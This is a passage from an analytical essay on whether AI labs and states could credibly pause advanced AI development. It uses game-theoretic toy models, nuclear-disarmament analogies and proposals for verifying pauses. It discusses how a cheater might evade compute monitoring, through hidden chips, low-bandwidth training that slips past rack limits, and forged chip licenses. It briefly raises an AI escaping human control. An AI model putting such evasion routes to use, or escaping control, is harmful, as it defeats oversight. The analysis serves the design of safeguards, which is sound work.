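The cost of an AI pause comes mostly in installments. Each month the developer loses the use of some chips and the revenue that better models would have earned, and these losses end when the pause ends. Quek distinguishes installments that the signaler must keep paying from those it can stop paying, and points out that the second kind creates its own commitment problem. A pause is the second kind, so the developer may also need to tie its hands by making the pause costly to abandon.

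Suppose an opportunist wants its rivals to stop so that it can get ahead. Being believed is worth 10 to it, and it loses 2 for each month it pauses. For a sincere developer, being believed is worth 8, and it loses only 1 a month because it values the safety work it does during the pause.

| Length of pause | Opportunist's net gain | Sincere developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8 | 7 |
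| 4 months | 2 | 4 |
| 6 months | −2 | 2 |
| 9 months | −8 | −1 |

The opportunist would pause for up to five months and the sincere developer for up to eight, so only a pause of between five and eight months distinguishes them. A rival that can wait six months will then know which kind of developer it faces, but a rival that has to decide in the first month learns nothing, because both kinds would pause for that long. Announcing a six-month pause doesn't help, since the opportunist can make the same announcement, wait for its rival to stop, and resume development.

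The five-to-eight-month range depends on the opportunist losing more each month than the sincere developer. If the opportunist could continue enough research in secret to cut its loss below 1.25 a month, it would outlast the sincere developer, and no length of pause would tell the two apart. Monitoring therefore makes a pause better evidence of sincerity as well as harder to cheat on.

Requiring a large payment up front would make matters worse. The opportunist would pay up to 10 to be believed and the sincere developer at most 8, so a price of 9 would deter only the sincere one. A penalty for resuming early would work better. If both could pledge to pause for six months and forfeit 9 for breaking the pledge, the opportunist would refuse, because it would lose 1 by quitting after a month (10 − 2 − 9) and 2 by completing the pause. The sincere developer would accept and gain 2, so the rival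 could tell on the first day which kind of developer it faced.

The penalty could also deter a sincere developer that might need to resume for a good reason. If it thought there was more than about a 22 percent chance of having to resume near the end, the expected penalty would exceed its gain of 2, and it would refuse as well. A developer loses little by trying a pause because it is free to resume, but it may have to give up some of that freedom to be believed early.

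### Promising not to use a decisive lead

A promise is even harder to believe if it concerns what a country will do once nobody can stop it. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use advanced AI to threaten their survival. The paper does not consider pauses, and in its scenario the United States keeps developing AI and may gain a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to get its way against any other country indefinitely. Adversaries who feared this might start a war to prevent it.

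Patell and Guest see two main obstacles. A penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and other countries might no longer be able to punish it. American intentions might also change, because new officials take over or overwhelming power tempts the current ones.

In some models of preventive war, an adversary can't tell from sunk costs or installment costs whether a government is restrained or aggressive. An aggressive government gains more from avoiding the war, since it goes on to dominate its adversary, so it will send any signal of this kind that a restrained government would send. Tied hands and reducible costs can still make a promise credible if the government would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. The adversary still doesn't learn which kind of government it faces, but even an aggressive one would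 do better to keep its word.

A penalty that large is hard to find. One of Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas is for the United States to house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But the chips might be worth too little to deter a breach, and a country with a decisive advantage might take them back by force.

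Patell and Guest conclude that credibility is hard to achieve if adversaries are certain that the United States will gain such an advantage and want to use it. Even many policies combined with technical breakthroughs might not be enough. They find credibility more achievable if adversaries have realistic doubts about whether the advantage is possible, whether the United States is on course to gain it, and whether the country would use it against them. Adversaries who expected to catch up would also need reassurance only until they did.

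Doubt helps because an adversary does not need complete trust to refrain from war. In one of the models it holds back as long as

*p* ≤ *c*/*V*

where *p* is the chance that the United States will turn on it, *c* is the cost of a preventive war and *V* is the loss if it is overpowered. Suppose *c* is 10 and *V* is 100. An adversary that is certain of a decisive American advantage will hold back only if it puts the chance of abuse at 10 percent or less. If it thinks there is an even chance that the advantage is possible, and an even chance that the United States would then get it, it can tolerate a 40 percent chance of abuse, because 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 10 percent.

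A promise to pause is easier to believe than this one, as long as the developer makes it before it has a decisive lead and while its rivals can still respond to a breach. But the result about installment costs still applies whenever the party that plans to cheat has the most to gain from being believed.

### Building trust in steps

Some scholars are more hopeful about reassurance. Yoder and Haynes (2020) describe a debate between offensive realists, who think states must assume the worst about each other, and scholars who think well-meaning states can always find a gesture that gives up enough to be believed but not so much that it is too risky to make. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed the standard model of how such reassurance could work and used it to discuss Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. In Kydd's model, trustworthy states can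 reassure each other if they will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy states will.

Repeated pauses could build trust in the same way. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that a developer is sincere, and that an opportunist would break each short pause half the time. If the developer keeps to one pause, the rival should raise its estimate to 57 percent, then to 73 percent after a second and 84 percent after a third. The rival can match each step with a small one of its own, so neither side has to risk much at the start.

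Short pauses test whether a developer can be trusted only if they would tempt an opportunist to cheat. An opportunist that prefers to wait for a pause in which cheating could be decisive will comply with all the short ones, and its rival will learn nothing from them. OpenAI's halts in 2026 were weak tests because the company had to repair its security anyway.

Kydd's condition also separates the hopeful view from the pessimistic one. Gorbachev's concessions were risky for a leader who wanted cooperation, and would have been riskier for one who expected a fight. In Patell and Guest's scenario, the aggressive government is the most eager to seem trustworthy. Which description fits an AI pause depends on how much an opportunist would give up by pausing. Yoder and Haynes note that little empirical work exists on how states reassure each other, and nobody has measured this for AI developers.

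### A halt as an alarm

A temporary halt can influence a rival that fully expects it to end. A developer knows things about its own models that outsiders don't, and by giving up revenue it shows that it takes some danger seriously. The rival only has to conclude that its own models might pose the same danger.

A pause fails as a warning if the rival can explain it in another way. The rival may suspect that the developer needed the chips for something else, or wants regulations that would protect its lead. A vague statement about safety doesn't rule out these explanations. Evidence that other companies' specialists could check on their own models would be more convincing than lost revenue. Amodei's September call for a slowdown is consistent with this, since it cited OpenAI's July incident and not OpenAI's pause. However, publishing such evidence might also help someone build the dangerous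 system.

### If one breakout ends the game

Rivals can build trust in steps only if there is always another step. Fearon's 1995 article describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can usually stay honest because a victim can retaliate. But a gunslinger who has been killed can't retaliate, so the prospect of future dealings doesn't protect either of them.

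*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, an online forum post, applies this reasoning to AI. It argues that the first developer to pass some level of capability could improve so fast that the others would give up, leaving nobody to punish it for breaking a pause. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* makes a similar argument about states. A country that breaks a treaty today risks its trade and military partnerships, but these may matter little to a country with a decisive lead.

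In the theory of repeated games, cooperation can last if, in each round, another round is likely enough. The forum post also claims that cooperation requires some chance that the game will go on forever, which is more than the theory requires. The more serious point is that the cheater chooses when the game ends and so escapes punishment.

In Gan's numerical example, a country that cheats gets 3.2 instead of 2.5, but if the two countries then race, it gets only 1.0 in each later round. If the same choice kept coming up, a 32 percent chance of another round would be enough to deter cheating. If a successful breakout ends the game, there are no later rounds in which to retaliate, so the parties have to rely on monitoring. The objection therefore rules out pauses that rely on retaliation afterward, but not those that rely on detecting cheating before a breakout succeeds.

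How much trust a country needs before joining a pause also depends on how final it thinks defeat would be. In the same example, a country that is cheated gets a payoff of 0.6, not much worse than the 1.0 it gets from racing. If it expects a race to follow its refusal to pause, it does better by joining unless it thinks the chance of being cheated is above 79 percent. If the payoff from being cheated were −10 instead of 0.6, that threshold would fall to 12 percent.

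A commenter on the forum post replied that the cheater might lose too, because an AI built in haste could escape everyone's control. If so, a country that understands the danger has less reason to cheat, and more time to study AI could improve everyone's prospects. The author answered that the people most likely to cheat are those who worry least about losing control. That is a good reason to monitor a pause closely, but it doesn't show that pausing is always the worse choice. The author reaches that conclusion by treating sanctions or military strikes as the worst outcome for a cheater who gets caught, and leaves out the possibility that the cheater succeeds and the AI is catastrophic.

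### Rival firms and rival states

The end-of-game objection is weaker between companies than between countries. A company that falls behind may lose customers, staff and investors, but it can usually recover or sell itself, and the winner must still obey courts and regulators. Companies also deal with each other often enough for reputation to matter. A government may fear for its country's independence, so it will want stronger proof that a rival has paused.

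Rival companies and governments also have different evidence. A company sees a competitor's product releases, hears from recruits and shared suppliers, and may use the same outside evaluators. From this it can judge roughly whether the competitor is still training, though perhaps only after weeks. A government has satellites, spies and diplomatic contacts, which are better for locating large data centers than for learning what the chips inside are doing.

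A foreign government also has to judge every developer in the country. Suppose there are five leading developers, and the foreign government is 90 percent confident that each has stopped. If its doubts about the five are independent, it can be only 59 percent confident that all of them have. It must also consider whether the country's own government is running a secret project.

Foreign governments may not treat a private company's decision to pause as private. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power after its AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go. In 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI awards worth up to $200 million for military uses of AI. Officials in Beijing could reasonably doubt that a company with such ties would stay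 paused if Washington wanted it to resume. A company can persuade competitors that it has paused by opening its records to evaluators they trust, but only the American government can tell Beijing how it would respond if the company resumed.

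## Using the ability to resume as a deterrent to cheating

A developer that can resume quickly is hard to trust because it can easily abandon a joint pause, but the same ability would help sustain the pause by deterring cheating. If a rival secretly breaks the pause, the developer can restart work as soon as it finds out, so the rival gains only a short lead. When both sides can respond this way, neither has much reason to cheat.

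An American government committee had a similar idea in 1946. Its Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own the world's nuclear plants. The authority could not have defended a plant against the country it was in, so the report recommended spreading similar plants among the major powers. A country that seized the plants on its territory would gain little, because the others could seize theirs. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea from this report into later plans for abolishing nuclear weapons.

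### Deterrence without weapons

The American journalist Jonathan Schell gave the idea its best-known form in *The Abolition* (1984). Earlier disarmament plans had needed something like a world government to punish violators, and few countries wanted one. Schell argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build the bomb, so a country that rearmed would soon face rivals that had rearmed too. He proposed that countries destroy their weapons but stay ready to make more, to a degree set by treaty. In his words, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". He later added in *The Power of Abolition* that if a great power such as Russia broke the agreement, other countries' only way to stop it would be to return to nuclear arms.

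Critics doubted that a disarmed country could rearm fast enough. In The New York Review of Books in October 1984, a reader defended Schell's hope that a country could rearm in about a month. Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of everything.

The political scientist Michael Mazarr's 1997 plan for "virtual nuclear arsenals" avoided this problem by letting countries keep more. They would store missiles, guidance systems, warheads and bomb material separately, and could assemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Mazarr's plan amounts to a suspended program, while Schell's is closer to a dismantled one. Perkovich and Acton, in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons* (2009), distinguish virtual arsenals, which a country could rebuild in weeks, from "surge capabilities", which would take months.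 They think virtual arsenals might also discourage allies of the former nuclear powers from building their own bombs, but are less sure that surge capabilities would.

Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international relations, objected that only finished weapons deter. A country might seize some territory before its victim could rebuild, then bet that the victim would not start a nuclear war to get it back. Ford adds that a country that wants the bomb because its neighbor has a stronger army may not mind if other countries rearm in response. Their ability to rearm deters a cheater only if the cheater needs to be the sole owner of the bomb. Similarly, an AI developer that needs a new model to stay in business might resume even if it expected its rivals to follow.

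### The fear of being second

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, argued that crises would be more dangerous if every side were ready to rebuild. He thought analysts should ask how many weapons a country could produce by a given date, instead of whether it has any. By that measure, a disarmed world would still contain a dozen or so nuclear powers, each with plans to rebuild quickly. If war seemed likely, every government would assume that the others were about to start rebuilding and would try to finish first. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' plants before they produced anything, or threaten to do so unless its rivals stopped and admitted inspectors.

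In reply to this kind of objection, Mazarr argued that countries were very unlikely to plan to fire weapons as soon as they had assembled them. Ford finds this unconvincing because a country that was losing a war, or saw a chance to remain the only nuclear power, might change its plans. Perkovich and Acton add that a country might provoke its adversary into a race by starting to rebuild just to show resolve. In *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, Acton (2016) asks under what conditions countries would have little reason to rearm merely because they feared an adversary might.

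One such condition is that the capacity to rebuild would survive an attack, because a cheater would then gain much less by finishing first. This is hard to arrange because rebuilding requires plants, bomb material, missiles and communications, and an attacker might need to destroy only one of them. Schell wanted countries to disperse their plants in an emergency, but Perkovich and Acton point out that he also wanted thorough inspections, which would reveal the plants' locations beforehand. A paused AI developer would have a similar weakness. It can keep copies of its model weights in many places, but its chips sit in a few large buildings that rivals can probably find.

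### Staying ready to test after 1963

The United States once promised to stay ready to resume atmospheric nuclear tests in order to win support at home for an arms control treaty. The treaty, which it signed with the Soviet Union and Britain in August 1963, banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Some senators worried that the Soviet Union would catch the country unprepared, as it had when an earlier testing moratorium ended in 1961. Kennedy (1963) made the promise in *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* and presented it as one assurance against secret Soviet testing. In September he sent a *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views* to calm the remaining fears.

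Congress tied its approval of the treaty to safeguards that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had proposed, according to an exhibit by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The third safeguard obliged the government to maintain the facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union abandoned the treaty.

By 1965 the United States could drop a test bomb from an aircraft two months after an order, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nevada Operations Office Planning Directive for Off-Continent Activities* (1970). In 1961 and 1962 it had needed more than seven months. The treaty required three months' notice before withdrawal, so the United States could have been ready to test by the time a Soviet withdrawal took effect.

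To stay in practice, the laboratories fitted out three jets as flying laboratories and held full-scale exercises in the Pacific every year from 1964 to 1968. They dropped dummy bombs full of devices that imitated the effects of a nuclear blast. The 1967 exercise involved 971 people. The crews also trained by flying scientific expeditions to study solar eclipses and the northern lights.

This readiness soon declined. In October 1969, partly because of budget pressure, the government decided to accept a slower response. It cut contractor support by about half and ended the joint exercises. The Atomic Energy Commission expected response times to rise to five or six months for early tests of new devices, and to 12 to 14 months for high-altitude tests of a missile defense warhead. According to Sandia, the program ended in 1975, after President Gerald Ford removed the word "promptly" from the safeguard.

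Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ever tested in the atmosphere again. The ban outlasted the American readiness program, so the program may have mattered more for winning Senate votes than for deterring Soviet cheating. Neither country stood to gain much by cheating, because both could keep developing weapons through underground tests and, as Kennedy had told the Senate, the treaty banned only tests the United States could police for itself.

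A government seeking support for an AI pause might have to make a similar promise to opponents who fear being caught unprepared. AI developers could keep that promise more easily than the test crews did, because serving customers would replace the exercises.

### Evidence from countries that could build a bomb

Political scientists have tested statistically whether latency, the ability to build a bomb, deters other countries. In *Almost Nuclear*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) compiled data on plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from 1939 to 2012 and used them to measure latency. Their first analysis suggested that countries with latency were less likely to become targets in military disputes. Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark (2017), in *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency*, were more skeptical of the benefits and stressed that latency can also bring a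 country trouble. Fuhrmann's book *Influence without Arms* (2024) finds evidence that latency can strengthen deterrence and increase a country's influence, but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

These studies give only weak support for relying on readiness to resume as a way to deter cheating on a pause. Countries choose whether to build such plants, and a dangerous neighbor may be one of their reasons, so comparing countries with and without them can mislead. Having a plant also doesn't show how quickly a country could produce a weapon. And a country that hesitates to start a military dispute with a latent power might still secretly break an agreement with it.

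### Fast and slow restarts

Suppose two AI developers have paused, and each would need six months of work after restarting to reach a forbidden capability. A fast restart takes half a month. A slow one takes six months, because the developer has to buy chips first. If one side decides to cheat, the other finds out two months later and begins its own restart at once. The cheater's lead is

*L* = *D* + *R*ₒ − *R*ₖ

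where *D* is the detection delay, *R*ₒ is the other side's restart time and *R*ₖ is the cheater's. The six months of remaining work cancel out because both sides have to do them.

| | Other side restarts fast | Other side restarts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheater restarts fast** | Cheater finishes 2 months ahead | Cheater finishes 7.5 months ahead |
| **Cheater restarts slowly** | Cheater finishes 3.5 months behind | Cheater finishes 2 months ahead |

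If both sides restart at the same speed, the cheater's lead equals the detection delay. Two slow restarts are still safer than two fast ones because they leave more time to settle the dispute. When the other side finds out, a slow cheater is ten months from the capability, while a fast one is four and a half months away. A false alarm also does less damage between slow developers, since neither could resume training before the other had a chance to explain. Slowing both sides therefore reduces the pressure to act quickly that worried Schelling, without increasing the reward for cheating.

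The pause is least stable when one side restarts fast and the other slowly. The fast side could gain a lead of seven and a half months by cheating. To match the fast side, the slow side would have to start five and a half months earlier, which would mean breaking the pause on suspicion alone. It might instead hide some chips as insurance. If the fast side suspects either, it has a reason to restart before the slow side is ready. Ford describes similar pressure in 1914, when Germany rushed to achieve its first military goals before Russia's slower army finished mobilizing. Mazarr wanted to prevent any country from gaining great leverage by rebuilding faster than the others.

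### When being first is worth too much

Readiness to resume cannot deter cheating if a very short lead, such as one month, is decisive. Even if the other side could restart instantly, a fast cheater would finish a month and a half ahead, because the other side can't respond until it discovers the cheating, so only quicker detection would help.

Cheating is also harder to deter when success has a larger payoff. In Gan's example, where the payoff from successful cheating is 3.2, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter it. The chance would have to be 92 percent if the payoff were 20, and more than 98 percent if it were 100.

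The threat to restart must also be believable. In Gan's model, it is believable only if the cheated side would rather race than wait. A developer that paused because it feared losing control of its AI might prefer to wait, since restarting would add a second dangerous project without stopping the first. Schell's countries had less reason to hesitate, because a country that rebuilds its bombs second can still deter the country that rebuilt first, provided its plants survive. A developer that finishes second can't count on its model to protect it from the first developer's.

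Governments may also be reluctant to admit they have found a violation. Ford cites David Kay, a former weapons inspector, who noted that Allied inspectors ignored evidence of German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars. Kay worried that leaders would do the same in a world of virtual arsenals, because admitting a violation would force them into very hard choices. A short restart time helps much less if leaders spend months disputing the evidence.

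### Which side to slow down

Making only one side's pause harder to reverse can weaken the arrangement. If both developers in the example can restart fast and one sells its chips, the sale may convince its rival that the seller is sincere, but it also raises the lead the rival could gain by cheating from two months to seven and a half. If both sold their chips together, the possible lead would stay at two months.

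However, equal restart times are the wrong target if one side is already ahead. Suppose the leader needs six months after restarting and the follower needs 12. If both can restart in half a month, the leader could finish eight months ahead by cheating. If the follower cheated, the leader would still finish four months ahead. If the leader alone accepted a slower restart of four and a half months, cheating would put it at most four months ahead instead of eight, and a follower that cheated could at best finish at the same time as the leader.

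In this case, slowing one side makes the pause more balanced. The parties should therefore compare breakout times, which include the remaining work, and first slow the side whose breakout time is shorter. A leader would probably accept less than four months of extra delay, because four months would leave it no margin for error. If the leader took even slightly more than two months to discover the cheating, the follower would finish first.

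The parties would have to agree on these breakout times before either gave anything up. Perkovich and Acton recommended that the nuclear powers have their weapons establishments jointly study which rebuilding capabilities each could tolerate in the others. Governments planning an AI pause could jointly study which restart times they could tolerate, then slow development on both sides in small matched steps so that neither is exposed for long.

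## Making a pause physically harder to reverse

Matched slowdowns require physical measures that both sides can take and check. Each measure should be judged by how long it would delay a developer that decided to break the pause, which can differ greatly from how much it slows one that complies. At Yongbyon, the disabling work was expected to delay full plutonium production by six to 18 months. For most AI measures, nobody has published a comparable estimate.

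A pause may also prove mistaken, in which case everyone will want the developer to resume work soon. An ideal measure would therefore take years to reverse without agreement but only hours with it.

### Using chips to serve customers

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the US government require AI companies to spend a minimum share of their compute running finished models for outside customers (inference). A 100 percent minimum would amount to a pause, because any chip that wasn't serving a customer would have to sit idle.

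A milder version would reserve 70 percent of chips for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a company that used the safety research chips to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors.

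Under the milder rule, a developer using 5 percent of 100,000 chips would need about 19 months for the 29-day training run from the earlier estimates. But all the chips would stay in the same buildings, on the same networks, so a developer that defied the rule could reassign them within days. The AI Futures Project does not estimate the delay. The rule might add some warning, since customers would notice if a developer suddenly took back most of its chips.

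A developer could also prepare for the end of the pause while obeying the rule. An outside firm could use the developer's model to generate training data and sell it to the developer, or the developer could save its customers' conversations to train on later. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. It accepts that companies might still stockpile data, and that engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. A developer could therefore be closer to the forbidden capability when the pause ends than when it began.

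If the pause proved mistaken, the developer would have earned revenue throughout and could resume training within days. Auditors with the same access as a privileged employee could check how the developer was using its chips. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could impose the simplest version now, with little preparation. An agreement with China would need stronger proof, and without preparation each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while.

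### Limiting training and counting chips

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, published a much stricter proposal in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth the size of the 29-day run. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could use up to 10²³ FLOP to train existing models further.

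Within 120 days, governments would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Large data centers could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of small clusters might have to move them to larger sites. Governments would give two weeks' notice before anyone moved chips, and would count broken chips as working until officials had certified their destruction. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the operator would have to turn them off.

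The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. At half their maximum speed, using 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the level at which training is banned. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could therefore train small models but would need years to train a banned one.

Better methods would weaken this limit. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, one year of progress would cut the two years to eight months. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, it would cut them to four months. The treaty therefore also restricts research on more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training across scattered sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and place auditors in some organizations. Scher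 and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, few enough to watch. But a new method may take only a page to write down, so the restrictions on research are probably the hardest part of the treaty to verify.

The treaty would add little delay if a government left it openly. The government could expel the inspectors and keep its chips, which would by then be gathered in known places with their networks intact. With 100,000 of them, it could finish the 10²⁶ run in a month. Gathering the chips would help mainly because other countries would know where they were and could disable them. If they did, the government would have to wait for new compute, from about six months to buy chips to three years to build a very large site.

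Scher and colleagues acknowledge that keeping existing AI chips may make breakout too fast. They estimate that if the world scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need "a decade or more" to build what it needed to break out. They decided against proposing this because they think monitoring can work and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Their treaty does allow limits on yearly chip production, so that no country can build up a surplus and then withdraw.

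The decade is a rough judgment that depends on the research ban. If methods kept improving threefold a year for ten years, a developer would need about 59,000 times less compute for the same result. Sixteen old H100s could then match today's 10²⁶ run in about 30 hours. Progress would probably slow without large experiments, but scrapping chips would delay breakout by much less than a decade if research continued freely.

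If the halt proved mistaken, the two governments could let training resume within days, though the researchers might have moved to other fields. Meanwhile, the world would have gone without better AI, and the United States would have given up its lead. Officials could find the largest data centers within days or weeks, but moving smaller clusters would take longer because the receiving sites might need more space. Scher and colleagues say governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

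### Placing chips within a rival's reach

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes a deal designed to deter open withdrawal. The United States and China take joint control of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to sites that both can audit. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, the United States puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, and its chips stop working unless China keeps sending them encrypted "continue" messages. China puts its data centers in Canada, and its chips depend on messages from the United States. If one country breaks the deal, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centers. The plan's term for this is mutually assured compute destruction.

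A cheater that lost its data centers would have to rebuild them, which could take years, especially if it also lost its chip factories. Nobody has published an estimate of this delay. It would also happen only if the other country carried out its threat, and Forethought, a research group otherwise sympathetic to the plan, doubts that it would.

In 2040, the United States would have 35 percent of the world's compute and China 20 percent. Each country would keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it held before the deal. If both destroyed what they could reach, China would fall from roughly half of America's compute to about a tenth. So if the United States cheated, China would damage its own position by retaliating. Both countries would also have to destroy the factories and robots that AI had helped to build, which by then could be most of their physical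 economies.

The cheater might also copy its model weights and research out of the data centers before the attack and start rebuilding with a lead. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. This would prevent hesitation but also remove the last chance for a person to recognize a false alarm.

#### What inspectors could verify

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, reports that the two countries expect to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country secretly using the other 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself.

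Even so, China could secretly train a model on the scale of 2026's leading ones long before it could start an intelligence explosion. Suppose it held 8 percent of the 20.2 million leading AI chips that Epoch AI counted, the share Forethought gives for the time before the deal. It could then hide about 24,000 chips. If each matched the chips in the earlier examples, they could finish a 10²⁶ run in about four months.

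At declared sites, inspectors would instead have to tell training from inference. One approach is to limit how fast chips can send data, because they exchange far more when training a model together than when serving customers. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to sending 10 megabytes a second, a rack would need 28 hours to send one full set of adjustments to a model with a trillion weights, at one byte per weight. A training run needs many thousands of such exchanges.

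But developers are learning to train with less communication. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites Google DeepMind research that achieved similar results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A hundredfold saving would cut the 28 hours to 17 minutes. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology for Plan A is one to two years away, and new training methods could make the first version obsolete.

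Officials would also have to decide what the evidence meant. The online essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how governments would see each other's compute and threaten to destroy it, but provides no real decision-making procedures. An unexplained burst of network traffic could come from a secret training run or a faulty sensor, and the countries would need a way to settle which before anyone destroyed a data center.

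The plan's authors individually give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. They also estimate a 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years.

#### Chips that pile up during the deal

Plan A would also build up the compute overhang, because it limits software progress while the number of chips keeps growing. Forethought calculates that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Plan A could therefore shorten breakout time even while making breakout less attractive.

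Forethought leans toward limiting chips first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that turned out to be the wrong choice, but to reverse a chip buildup they would have to persuade owners to destroy valuable data centers. The drawback is that governments can count chips but can't easily stop new methods from leaking to secret projects. Forethought also thinks adding chips is probably a safer way to make AI more capable than developing new methods, because developers can keep using designs whose reasoning people can read.

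### Chips that stop without permission

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "compute pause button", a set of controls that would let governments stop large training runs. Under one of these controls, offline licensing, each chip counts its operations and shuts down or slows when it reaches the number its license allows. To continue, the owner needs a new license, which officials can deliver by hand to a site without an internet connection. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on after the sale.

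The size of the license determines how much a developer can do after it decides to cheat. Suppose each of 100,000 chips has just received a 30-day license. The developer could finish the 29-day run before the licenses ran out. With one-day licenses, it would complete only about 3.5 percent of the run, but customers would lose service within a day if an office closed or a delivery failed.

Officials could also require several parties to sign each license. Suppose each party decides independently, with a 10 percent chance of approving a restart it should refuse and a 10 percent chance of refusing one it should approve.

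| Signatures needed | Chance that a wrongful restart goes ahead | Chance that the parties block a justified restart |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| Both of two | 1 percent | 19 percent |
| Any two of three | 2.8 percent | 2.8 percent |

Three signers would make both errors less likely than one. However, the United States and China might not find a third party they both trust, and with only two signers, either country could prolong a pause long after the reasons that justified it no longer applied.

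Al Ramiah and colleagues think chipmakers could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within about a year. They rate this version's resistance to tampering as low, and warn that someone might forge licenses. Such licensing could probably restrain a company that feared prosecution, but not a government with skilled engineers and its own data centers.

Secure hardware would be harder to defeat. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks and can restrict what the chip does. In one version, the second processor attaches a receipt to each intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total for the finished model. Without that total, a developer could get around a limit on operations by splitting a large run into many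 small ones.

Developers of these devices have built prototypes but nothing ready for data centers. *can hardware save us from software*, an online forum post, reports roughly $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration in November 2024. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* lists unsolved technical problems. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) adds that the devices must withstand physical attack, possibly by governments, without exposing their owners' secrets.

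Scher and colleagues expect such locks to need two to five years of development before they could resist a capable government that feared being caught. New chips with locks might then take four more years to spread. Adding locks to old chips might take only one or two years, if officials already knew where the chips were. Until then, a developer could use chips without locks.

No one has estimated how long a developer would need to break a good lock. A lock's main advantage is that the signers could release it within hours if the pause proved mistaken. Outsiders could inspect the devices and their published designs, but they would also need to know that the developer had no other chips.

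### Deleting model weights

A developer that deletes its best model can recover in three ways. It can find a surviving copy, train the model again, or start from the best model that it can still get and improve that. The setback is the shortest of these:

*S* = min(*c*, *r*, *p*)

Here *c* is the time to recover a copy, *r* the time to retrain and *p* the time to improve another model to the same level. Retraining would take about three and a half months under the earlier assumptions, so deletion can't delay a fully equipped developer by more than that. If a copy survives, the delay could be minutes.

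Deleting a model also cannot set a developer back further than the best public model, because no government can recall weights that people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept this, so their treaty limits further training of old models instead of trying to remove them. A developer that had deleted its own model but kept its training data and software might improve a public one faster than it could start again, although nobody has estimated how fast.

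Deletion is also very hard to prove. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. An inspector can watch an engineer erase a file but can't know how many copies the developer has already made. Inspectors in South Africa could compare the country's remaining uranium with records of what its plants had produced. Copying a file uses up no material, so inspectors have no similar balance to check. Even the erased drive may still hold data in reserve areas that the computer can't normally reach.

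If a developer deleted its model's weights and the pause proved mistaken, it would have to spend three and a half months and about $140 million of computing to recover the model. Safety researchers would meanwhile have lost the model they might most want to study. Deletion is possible today but seems a poor choice for a short pause unless the weights themselves are the danger, for example because the developer can't protect them from theft.

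### Sharing control of model weights

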